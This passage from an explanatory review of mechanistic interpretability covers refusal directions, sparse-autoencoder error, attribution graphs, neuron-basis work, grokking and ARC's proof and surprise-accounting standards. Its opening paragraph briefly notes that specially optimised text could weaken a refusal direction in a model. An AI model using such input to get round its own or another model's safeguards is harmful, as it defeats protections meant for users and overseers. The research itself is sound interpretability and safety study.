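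This matters for refusal because the researchers found their directions in different ways. Arditi and colleagues calculated candidate directions as differences of means, without using their effects, and then used effects to choose among them. Wollschläger and colleagues trained their cones to produce effects, so those directions are more likely to exploit routes that the network does not normally use. They found that specially optimised text could weaken one of their independent directions, which shows that input alone can affect it, but not that ordinary requests do. One could compare the effect of each cone direction with the effect of patching the whole residual stream at the same layer, using pairs of requests that differ only in whether they are harmful. If a direction had a larger effect than the whole patch, the excess would be poor evidence for an additional refusal mechanism.

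## What do dictionaries of features leave unexplained?

The refusal feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku came from a learned dictionary, and Anthropic's researchers found that activity missing from the dictionary also interacted with that feature. Every such dictionary leaves out some activity, but researchers can study what is missing. Because they train the dictionary to reconstruct whole activations rather than one chosen direction, they can subtract its reconstruction from the original activation and examine the difference.

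### Reconstruction and error

The usual tool for learning a dictionary is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation $x$ as a sum of a few entries:

$$x = \hat{x} + e(x), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Each entry $d_i$ is a fixed direction, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a constant. Training makes the reconstruction error $e(x)$ small while keeping most of the $f_i(x)$ at zero, either by penalizing active features or by retaining only the $k$ largest.

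The dictionary has many more entries than the activation has numbers because of superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes superposition as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. An activation of 4,000 numbers has room for only 4,000 perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more features if their directions overlap slightly and few are active at once.

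The standard measure of what a dictionary misses is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. An FVU of 0.1 means that the squared error is a tenth of what one would get by always guessing the average. Researchers often report this as 90 per cent of variance explained.

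A low FVU can be misleading, because squared error gives the most weight to the directions with the largest numbers. Many language models produce massive activations, which are huge values at a few positions and in a few dimensions. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied, 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance lay along a single direction. If $w$ is that direction's share of the variance, then

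$$\text{FVU} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{main}} + (1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}.$$

A dictionary reconstructs the main direction almost perfectly, so when $w$ is close to 1, the total variance explained barely depends on how well the dictionary reconstructs the rest. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the dictionaries explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the main direction.

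Delisle and Tan then removed the main direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This cut the error in the other directions by about a third in Qwen, but by less than 5 per cent in the other models they tested. So massive activations distort the measure in many models but cause little of the error itself in most of them. The distortion is smaller in some published dictionaries. In Gemma Scope 2, a set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma models, the FVU outside the main direction is about twice the total.

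### What the error costs in predictions

Variance is a property of activations, and a small error in them could still make the network much worse at predicting text. To measure this effect, researchers replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ and run the rest of the network. They usually report the result as loss recovered, the same measure as in causal scrubbing.

The baseline is often an activation of all zeros, which leaves the network almost useless. Suppose the loss is 2.0 for the intact network, 2.2 with the reconstruction, and 12.0 with zeros. The loss recovered is then $1 - 0.2/10 = 98$ per cent, which sounds nearly complete.

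It looks much worse next to an ordinary, weaker language model. Suppose that loss is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is the computation spent on training, so that ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11 per cent. A model with a loss of 2.2 would then have needed only

$$\left(\frac{2.2}{2.0}\right)^{-1/0.05} = 1.1^{-20} \approx 0.15$$

of the original's compute. On this scale, inserting the dictionary wastes 85 per cent of the training compute.

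The numbers above are invented, but a real case is similar. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an OpenAI study in which inserting a dictionary of 16 million entries into GPT-4 raised its loss to that of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute. Loss is an average over text, so the altered GPT-4 need not make the same mistakes as the weaker model. But the result shows that the part of GPT-4's activations missing from the dictionary accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4 and a model trained with far less compute.

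### Is the error worse than noise?

Any change to an activation is likely to do some harm, so the size of the harm means more with a comparison. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a test by Wes Gurnee, who compared the reconstruction with an activation disturbed by random noise of the same length:

$$x_{\text{noise}} = x + \|e(x)\|\,u,$$

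where $u$ is a random direction of length one. The reconstruction and the noisy activation are equally far from $x$, yet the reconstruction raised the loss more. Gurnee called the errors pathological. The result suggested that dictionaries lose information the network particularly needs.

Two follow-up studies changed the comparison by pushing the activation along the difference between two randomly chosen real activations instead of in a random direction. The gap between reconstruction error and noise then disappeared.

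The likely reason is that activations vary mostly along a small part of the space, and later layers respond mostly to those directions. If activations varied along only 100 of 4,000 dimensions, about 97.5 per cent of a random push's squared length would lie in directions along which activations don't normally vary. A dictionary's error is computed from real activations, so it lies in the directions to which later layers respond. On this evidence, the error is about as harmful as a step of the same length towards some other activation, so its effect is no longer puzzling, though it still increases the network's loss.

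### How much of the error is predictable?

Engels and colleagues asked whether the error has any structure, using published dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted a linear map from the activation to the error and split the error in two:

$$e(x) = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear}} + \underbrace{e(x) - Bx}_{\text{nonlinear}}.$$

The split can distinguish between kinds of dictionary error, as an activation made of two numbers, $(x_1, x_2)$, illustrates. A dictionary that reproduces $x_1$ exactly but has no entry for $x_2$ leaves an error of $(0, x_2)$, which is a linear function of the activation. Another dictionary might have both entries but round $x_1$ to the nearest whole number. Its error rises and falls repeatedly as $x_1$ grows, so a linear map predicts almost none of it.

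The linear map predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error on activations held back from the fitting, depending on the dictionary. The length of the error was more predictable, at 70 to 95 per cent. Shrinkage, a known fault in which reconstructions come out too short, can explain only part of this predictability. The reconstructions were about 10 per cent too short, but the predicted error pointed in a clearly different direction from the activation.

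Larger dictionaries had less linear error, as expected if they add missing features. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, however, the nonlinear error stayed at about the same fraction of the variance as the dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features stayed the same. In other layers it fell somewhat, though few dictionaries were available there. Large dictionaries also tended to do badly on the same tokens as small ones. Extrapolating the trend, Engels and colleagues expect that some linear error would also remain at any dictionary size.

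They suggest that the error has three sources:

- features that the network represents linearly but the dictionary has not learned;
- dense activity, which no sum of a few directions can capture;
- mistakes that the dictionary introduces itself, for example by giving a feature the wrong strength.

They hypothesize that the nonlinear error comes mostly from the dictionary's own mistakes. To test the method, they used a dictionary's reconstructions as artificial activations, whose contents they knew, and added noise at different points. The estimate of introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to the reconstruction, but at only 0.14 with the noise added to the activation. A similar test on sums of random directions failed, so the estimate depends on real features being arranged much like the dictionary's.

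Other experiments are harder to interpret. Engels and colleagues trained separate dictionaries on the linear and nonlinear errors. The dictionary for the nonlinear error had an FVU of 0.59, against 0.54 for the linear one, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. This is consistent with the nonlinear error containing fewer unlearned features, although the difference is small. A better procedure for choosing which features are active reduced the total FVU by 3 to 5 per cent but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. If the dictionary does introduce the nonlinear error, a poor choice of active features is apparently not the main reason.

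The nonlinear error affects the output. When the researchers added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the network's loss improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. Undoing a dictionary's corruption of an activation will improve the predictions however the network uses that activation, so the improvement doesn't show that the network computes with something dictionaries cannot express.

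### Several things called dark matter

Researchers often call what dictionaries miss "dark matter", but they apply the term to different quantities. Engels and colleagues mean all the unexplained variance. O'Neill and colleagues mainly mean the linear part of it, which they take to be unlearned features. Shi, Li and colleagues discuss dark matter together with the error that accumulates when dictionaries replace parts of several layers at once.

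One can also count the concepts a dictionary lacks. O'Neill and colleagues recall that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, while a dictionary of 34 million entries had features for only about 60 per cent of them. Boroughs that rarely come up in text contribute almost nothing to the variance, so the FVU could be very low even if all of them were missing.

These quantities do not always rise and fall together. O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 on about 195,000 medical questions and answers instead of general text. Their dictionaries explained roughly 15 to 20 per cent more of the variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope dictionaries and recovered more of the loss, so there was less dark matter in the first two senses. But a larger share of the remaining error was nonlinear, which is the hardest kind to explain.

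This is good evidence that some of what dictionaries usually leave unexplained results from how their limited capacity is allocated. It does not support the researchers' stronger conclusion that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn every feature a domain requires, because the nonlinear error remains. There is also no reason to expect a dictionary trained on medical text to do well on other text. O'Neill and colleagues cite a study in which dictionaries trained on general text lacked features for refusal, while those trained on chats had them.

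### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

A dictionary may not explain even the part of the activations that it reconstructs. Shi, Li and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale, from claims that a feature is present in the activations up to claims that it explains the network's computation, and reconstruction supports only claims near the bottom. They cite an experiment in which dictionaries whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

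Delisle and Tan examined the features that seem to matter most, those whose ablation raises the loss furthest. In five models with massive activations, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match in a dictionary trained from a different random start, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random. Each dictionary represented the one dominant direction with a different set of features. After the researchers removed that direction from the training data, 73 to 99.5 per cent of the top features recurred. Without that step, a study that selected its features by ablation would mostly have described features that depended on the random start.

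A feature can also match a concept without having any causal effect. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, compared a published dictionary for GPT-2 small with directions for 83 concepts. Only seven concepts had a close match, and one of the matching features had no causal effect. Seven matches are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the one failure is a reason to intervene on a feature before trusting its label.

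### Attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes activations at one place in a network by reconstructing them from features, but it does not show how the network gets from one set of features to the next. For that, researchers use a transcoder, which approximates an MLP layer's computation by predicting the layer's output from its input.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a^k$ holds the feature strengths at layer $k$, the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

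$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k \to \ell} a^{k}.$$

The largest had 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A replacement network uses these predictions in place of every MLP layer's output and leaves attention as it was. In the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The researchers kept only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80 per cent confident, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens. Even so, errors compound from layer to layer, and the replacement does not reliably reproduce the original's behaviour.

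The researchers therefore correct it for each prompt they study. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation at their values from the original run, and add back the exact error of each prediction. The corrected network then gives exactly the same output as the original. This would be true even with a terrible dictionary, because the larger errors would also be added back. The match is therefore no evidence that the explanation is good.

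An attribution graph then shows how the output arose on that prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

the strength of $s$ times the weight of its connection to $t$. Because everything else is fixed, the edges into a feature add up to its total input. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. They show where unexplained activity affected the output, but not what produced it.

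Ameisen and colleagues summarise the role of the errors with two scores. The replacement score is the share of the influence on an output that goes back to the prompt through features alone. Suppose an output gets 80 per cent of its input from one feature and 20 per cent from an error node, and that feature gets half its input from the prompt's tokens and half from another error node. The replacement score is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent. The completeness score measures how much of each important node's immediate input comes from something other than an error. It is higher in this example because it gives partial credit for a step that the graph mostly explains.

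A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes while reducing the behaviour explained by 20 per cent. A published graph therefore leaves unexplained both that 20 per cent and whatever enters through the error nodes.

### What the graphs miss

The largest omission that Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge is attention. Their graphs show what information moves between positions but not why the network moved it. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but "National" has almost no influence in it. The researchers suspect that "National" matters mainly because it changes where the network attends. The refusal mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku also worked by changing attention, so a graph of this kind would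 have shown its effects but not what caused them.

The researchers check their graphs by changing features in the original network and comparing the results with the graph's predictions. The two broadly agree, with some deviations. But these experiments also hold attention fixed, so they cannot detect the missing attention effects. The researchers also usually reverse a feature's sign instead of setting it to zero, a choice they discuss in connection with unexplained variance. This larger change makes effects easier to see but is a weaker test of how much the feature normally contributes.

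Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows how far such a graph can be trusted. To work out 36 + 59, the network uses one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the feature for the 6 in 36 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the network had taken the last digit from 9 + 9 and left the tens digit unchanged. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for the 9 in 59 should give 92, from 6 + 6, but the network answered 91. The graph correctly showed which digit would change, but the arithmetic explanation of the first result did not predict the second.

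Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced the graphs, no longer has fully decomposing a network in this way as its main aim. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has moved towards research with nearer-term uses in AI safety, such as investigating unwanted behaviour. Lindsey's reasons include the growing need for that work, so the change alone does not show that the team considers dictionaries a failure.

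### The case for going back to neurons

Researchers turned to dictionaries because single neurons seemed hopeless to interpret. In 2023, raters at Anthropic could form no hypothesis about the median neuron of a small model, and an OpenAI team found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata had started the OpenAI project and works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

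If Cammarata is right, the remainder looks different. The output of an MLP layer is exactly a sum over its neurons,

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j(x)\, w_j,$$

where $a_j(x)$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_j$ is the fixed vector it writes to the residual stream. The equation resembles the one for a dictionary, but it has no error term. Whatever a transcoder fails to reproduce in this layer is a fault of the transcoder, because the network's own parts reproduce all of it. The open question is whether people can understand those parts.

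Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activation and one for negative. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Many jobs that seem unrelated developed from one another. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters together.

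The essay presents its view as a working hypothesis, and the audits are preliminary. Cammarata says the figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron that responds to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and these could count as one thing or three.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also from Goodfire, supply measurements from another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. They report three main results:

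- Zeroing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent.
- Most neurons had either one kind of role or one that far outweighed the rest in its effects.
- From a written description of a neuron, a second model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and could simulate its strong activations well enough to undo 73 per cent of the damage from ablating it.

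On the illustrative curve used earlier, a 2.9 per cent increase in loss corresponds to removing about 44 per cent of the training compute, so the weak activations matter more than one would guess from the percentage. The 95 per cent comes from distinguishing passages that activate the neuron from random text, which is much easier than distinguishing them from passages on similar subjects. The 73 per cent is a share of the damage that a simulation could at best repair, and it applies where the neuron fires strongly.

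*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, supports the claim in a different way, by examining what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These subjects are unrelated, but the neuron's effect on the output is to add the name "John". In the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. A neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions, so this figure is not comparable with Cammarata's.

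Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods. The neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than searching for keywords or similar text.

### Doubts about the neuron basis

The sharpest criticism concerns the number of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models. It allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

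| Model family | Parameters | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the models grow faster than the share falls, so the number of neurons to explain on each token rises. Anthropic's graphs have around a hundred active features per token position before pruning. The comparison is rough because the models and the accuracy differ, but it shows that avoiding reconstruction error leaves more units to explain.

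Goodfire's own model also looks less sparse when the count includes its shared expert, a group of neurons that processes every token. The 92.2 per cent figure leaves this group out. When it is included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. If all the neurons are ranked together, 12 per cent are enough.

A separate problem is that an expert's neurons may seem selective partly because the router sends the expert only certain tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not run this check on the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

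The evidence from older networks is mixed. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, principal components gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did. Cammarata would probably reply that old designs were unusually messy. When Cammarata retrained another early image network, InceptionV1, with modern improvements to its design, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, up from almost none. The same could be true of AlexNet, but InceptionV1 alone is not enough evidence to conclude that.

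### Moving the remainder

Some of the unexplained remainder appears to come from the dictionaries themselves, because changing the text used to train them, or removing one dominant direction, reduced the error without any change to the network. Neurons provide further evidence, since they describe each MLP layer with no reconstruction error.

That does not mean the layer is understood. If a description captures only a neuron's strong activations, the weak ones remain unexplained, just as a dictionary leaves part of the layer's activity unexplained. A fair comparison of the two approaches would replace every neuron in a layer with a simulation based on its written description, do the same for every feature in a transcoder, and express each resulting loss as the training compute needed to reach it. Goodfire's 73 per cent comes from ablating and simulating neurons one at a time. If all were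 simulated at once, small errors in thousands of neurons could add up, or the rest of the network could compensate for them.

Neurons also account only for the MLP layers, not attention, so describing every neuron would still not explain why the 18-layer model needs the word "National" to write "DAG".

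## Has any network been explained completely?

Researchers have come close to explaining whole networks, but only small ones that do a single calculation. How close they have come depends on the standard for a complete explanation. One group reports fully reverse-engineering a network with more than 200,000 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training, mainly weights). Another group, using a stricter standard, is fairly confident that it understands a network with 32 parameters, but not one with 432.

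### Adding numbers on a circle

The network with over 200,000 parameters adds modulo 113, meaning it subtracts 113 from any sum that reaches 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered those pairs correctly but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed learning grokking.

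The finished network treats addition as rotation. Imagine the numbers arranged around a circle, with each step of 1 covering $k/113$ of a full turn, where $k$ is a frequency. The network then works in three steps:

1. The input weights turn each number into the sine and cosine of its angle.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the sine and cosine of the two angles added together, as in $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$.
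3. The output weights compare the result with the angle of every possible answer $c$.

The network does this at five key frequencies, so the logit for $c$ is roughly

$$\sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\},$$

where each $\alpha_k$ is a fixed weight. For the right answer, every cosine is 1. A single frequency would barely separate some wrong answers from the right one. An answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998 at frequency 14, because eight steps of 14/113 make almost exactly one full turn. But it gets −0.99 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and this one about 1.4.

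### The five frequencies against everything else

Nanda and colleagues wrote the network's logits for all the pairs as a sum of waves, then deleted waves to test the key frequencies against the rest. They also found ten directions in the MLP layer, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency, and tested those the same way.

| Change to the finished network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
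| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP layer | 0.00000012 |
| Remove only the ten directions | 5.27 |
| For comparison, a uniform guess among 113 answers | 4.73 |

The network performs slightly better without the complement (everything outside the ten directions), so the complement contributes nothing useful here. Removing the ten directions makes the network perform worse than guessing, so no backup mechanism compensates for their loss. Few explanations in larger networks have done so well on both tests. However, both tests intervene late in the network, so they would not reveal two earlier routes that feed the same ten directions.

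The researchers also applied these ablations to earlier versions of the network. They measured restricted loss, which keeps only the key frequencies, and excluded loss, which removes only the key frequencies and is measured on the training pairs. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing the five key ones should raise the loss only slightly until the network starts to rely on the rotation method.

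The network memorised its training pairs for the first 1,400 passes. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall because the rotation circuit was forming. The network then improved suddenly on unseen pairs as it shed its memorised answers. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and apply them retroactively. Nobody could have calculated excluded or restricted loss during training without knowing which five frequencies the network would end up using.

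### What the first account missed

The explanation is less complete inside the MLP layer. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula in sines and cosines of one frequency accounts for over 85 per cent of the variance. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent, but the other 79 neurons ran normally during that test. The formulas describe the neurons' outputs but don't show how their weights produce them.

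Later work found that other networks solve the same problem differently. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, summarises a study in which some networks used the rotation method, called the Clock algorithm. Others used the Pizza algorithm or something more complicated. The Pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer.

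Nanda and colleagues found that their results broadly held for other network depths and other primes, but the rotation method was still not universal. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm for the task. Two networks can therefore share a mechanism at one level of description but differ at a more detailed level.

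### Turning an explanation into a proof

An ablation test shows how a network performs when its unexplained parts take particular values, such as zero or their mean. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses the worst possible values instead. The share of inputs the network still gets right is then a proven lower bound on its true accuracy.

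*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the proof method as a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on accuracy. A proof is judged by its tightness (the bound divided by the true accuracy) and its length (the number of arithmetic operations). Running the network on every input gives a perfect bound but a very long proof. Claiming that the accuracy is at least zero takes no work but gives no information about the network. A good explanation should allow a short proof of a high bound.

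Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head and no MLP layer, and their average accuracy is 99.92 per cent. In their explanation, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it.

There are about 17 million inputs, but the network's structure makes most checks unnecessary. For example, the researchers prove that the network gets (5, 20, 9, 12) right if it gets right the simpler inputs with the same largest and last numbers and at most one other number, such as (5, 20, 5, 12) and (9, 20, 9, 12). Each simpler input can help certify many more varied ones. Their "cubic" proof uses this shortcut, and even shorter proofs rely on the details of the explanation.

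| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic: check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention depends on size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick described below | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows show how knowledge of the network can improve a bound without making the proof longer. Suppose the score is $f + g$, where $f = y$ and $g = -y$, and $y$ can be anything from 0 to 10. The score is always 0. But if we find the lowest value of each part separately, we get 0 for $f$ and −10 for $g$, so the bound is −10. $f$ and $g$ can't both take these values, because $y$ would have to be 0 and 10 at the same time. If we know that $g$ depends mainly on $y$, we can move its average for each $y$ into $f$, which raises the bound to 0 in this example.

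More faithful explanations also gave tighter bounds. One set of proofs treats attention as if it depended on a single direction, the size of the number. For proofs of the same length, the bounds were higher for networks where this was closer to true.

### How harmless errors add up

Parts of this explanation look almost perfect when tested by ordinary ablation. According to the explanation, the order of the numbers doesn't matter to attention, and zeroing the part of the attention calculation that depends on order leaves average accuracy at 99.93 per cent. Yet the short proofs guarantee an accuracy of only about 70 per cent.

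A proof has to allow for every way small errors might combine. Suppose the right answer leads by 4 logits, and each of 100 components adds an unexplained error of 0.1, up or down. If the directions are random, the errors mostly cancel and typically total about 1, so the network almost never makes a mistake. In the worst case, though, all the errors favour the wrong answer and total 10, enough to reverse the result. Unless the proof can rule this case out, it can't guarantee that the network will answer correctly.

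This happened in the trained transformers, where several matrices multiplied together determine where the head attends. The main direction of their product is about 620 times as strong as the next, so approximating the product by that one direction causes little error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, and the bound on accuracy became trivial. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up.

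A loose bound may therefore mean only that nobody has explained why the leftovers are harmless, so it does not show that the proposed mechanism is wrong. The two standards mentioned at the start differ partly over whether a complete explanation should include that reason.

### Measuring an explanation in bits

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, funded this work but considers proof too strict for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* makes a comparison with the digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, but a tenth is a sensible estimate because nobody has found a pattern. ARC wants to treat networks the same way, assuming that unexplained parts have no structure until someone points it out. In the example above, it would expect a total error of about 1, not 10. ARC's estimate for the networks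 that find the largest number came much closer to their true accuracy than the proven bounds did. But an estimate can be wrong, because an overlooked pattern might make the errors add up instead of partly cancelling.

For ARC, explaining a trained network means deducing its loss or accuracy from its structure, without running it on examples. One way to grade such an estimate is surprise accounting:

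$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

The explanation and the behaviour are both measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of guessing a coin toss correctly. The explanation takes more bits each time it relies on something that could have been otherwise. The behaviour takes more bits if it is still surprising after the explanation.

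ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It outputs "true" for all 256 input combinations. The top and bottom halves receive the same inputs, and a final OR gate combines their outputs.

| What one has noticed | Surprise of explanation | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
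| Also, how the NOT gates in the two halves match | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half is an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is treated as a coin toss that came up "true", so the total surprise is 256 bits. Knowing that the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs "true" three-quarters of the time on random inputs, reduces the surprise of each output to $\log_2(1/0.75) = 0.415$ bits. In the full pattern, one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other. A statement or its negation is always true, so no surprise remains in the outputs. The 23 bits come from noticing the last gate, the 15 matching places for NOT gates and the seven pairs of AND and OR gates.

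ARC calls a network fully understood when the total bits of surprise are no greater than the bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. A network can meet this standard without having an elegant explanation. If it has only memorised facts, the best explanation may be a list of those facts.

ARC now relies more on another test, which compares the estimate's error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. *Competing with sampling* makes clear that people need not understand the explanation. It could be as large and unreadable as the network, provided an algorithm can use it to produce a good estimate. By this standard, a clear and accurate description of every component would still be incomplete if it could not be used to estimate the loss.

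### Ten parameters, then 32, then 432

Hilton (2026) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters for testing such explanations. ARC has worked longest on the networks that read a sequence of numbers and give the position of the second largest. These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a small set of hidden neurons after each.

The smallest network that ARC's *AlgZoo* examines has two hidden neurons and ten parameters. It reads two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and has to find the smaller one. It fails about once in 13,000 tries. An ideal version, with every weight set to 1 or −1, is easy to follow. After it reads both numbers, one neuron holds $x_1 - x_0$ and the other holds $x_0 - x_1$, with negative values replaced by zero. The active neuron shows which number is smaller.

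The trained network only approximates this. The difference between its two logits has the form $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, but the coefficients $a_0$ and $a_1$ change between six regions of possible inputs. ARC counts the surprise of the explanation as follows:

- Checking the signs of the ten parameters, and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1 in size, costs 14 bits.
- In four regions, it is enough to know which coefficient is larger. This costs 4 bits.
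- In the other two regions, the coefficients have to be almost equal, and they match to about one part in 2,048. This costs 11 bits per region, or 22 in all.

The total is 40 bits. The calculation also predicts the error rate of one in 13,000, so almost no surprise remains. ARC judges that 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the network and concludes that it understands the network fully. ARC did not measure the optimisation separately, so the conclusion rests partly on judgement.

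Checking region by region soon becomes impractical, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. The network with 32 parameters reads three numbers and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries to combine cases for this network, and the resulting estimate was about as efficient as sampling. ARC believes that it "more-or-less" understands this network, but is less sure than it is for the smaller one.

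The network with 432 parameters has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is 95.3 per cent accurate. ARC worked out what five of the neurons do. One roughly holds the largest number before the latest one, and another holds how far the latest number exceeds that. The other three hold variations on the largest number so far, two of which leave out one earlier number. Leaving out a number can help find the second-largest. In the sequence 4, 9, 7, the largest remaining number is 7 if the 9 is left out, but 9 if either of the others is.

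ARC used this idea to design a network by hand that reaches 99 per cent, but knowing a good way to do the task is not enough to explain how the trained network does it. The handmade network has 22 hidden neurons, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's 16 to them. The descriptions of the first five of those 16 are approximate, and nobody has worked out how their errors affect the answer. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections.

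Even for a network this small, sampling is a demanding standard for an explanation to meet. One run of the network takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 29 million, which is enough to estimate the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. An explanation would have to do as well with the same amount of computation, which ARC says would be a major breakthrough.

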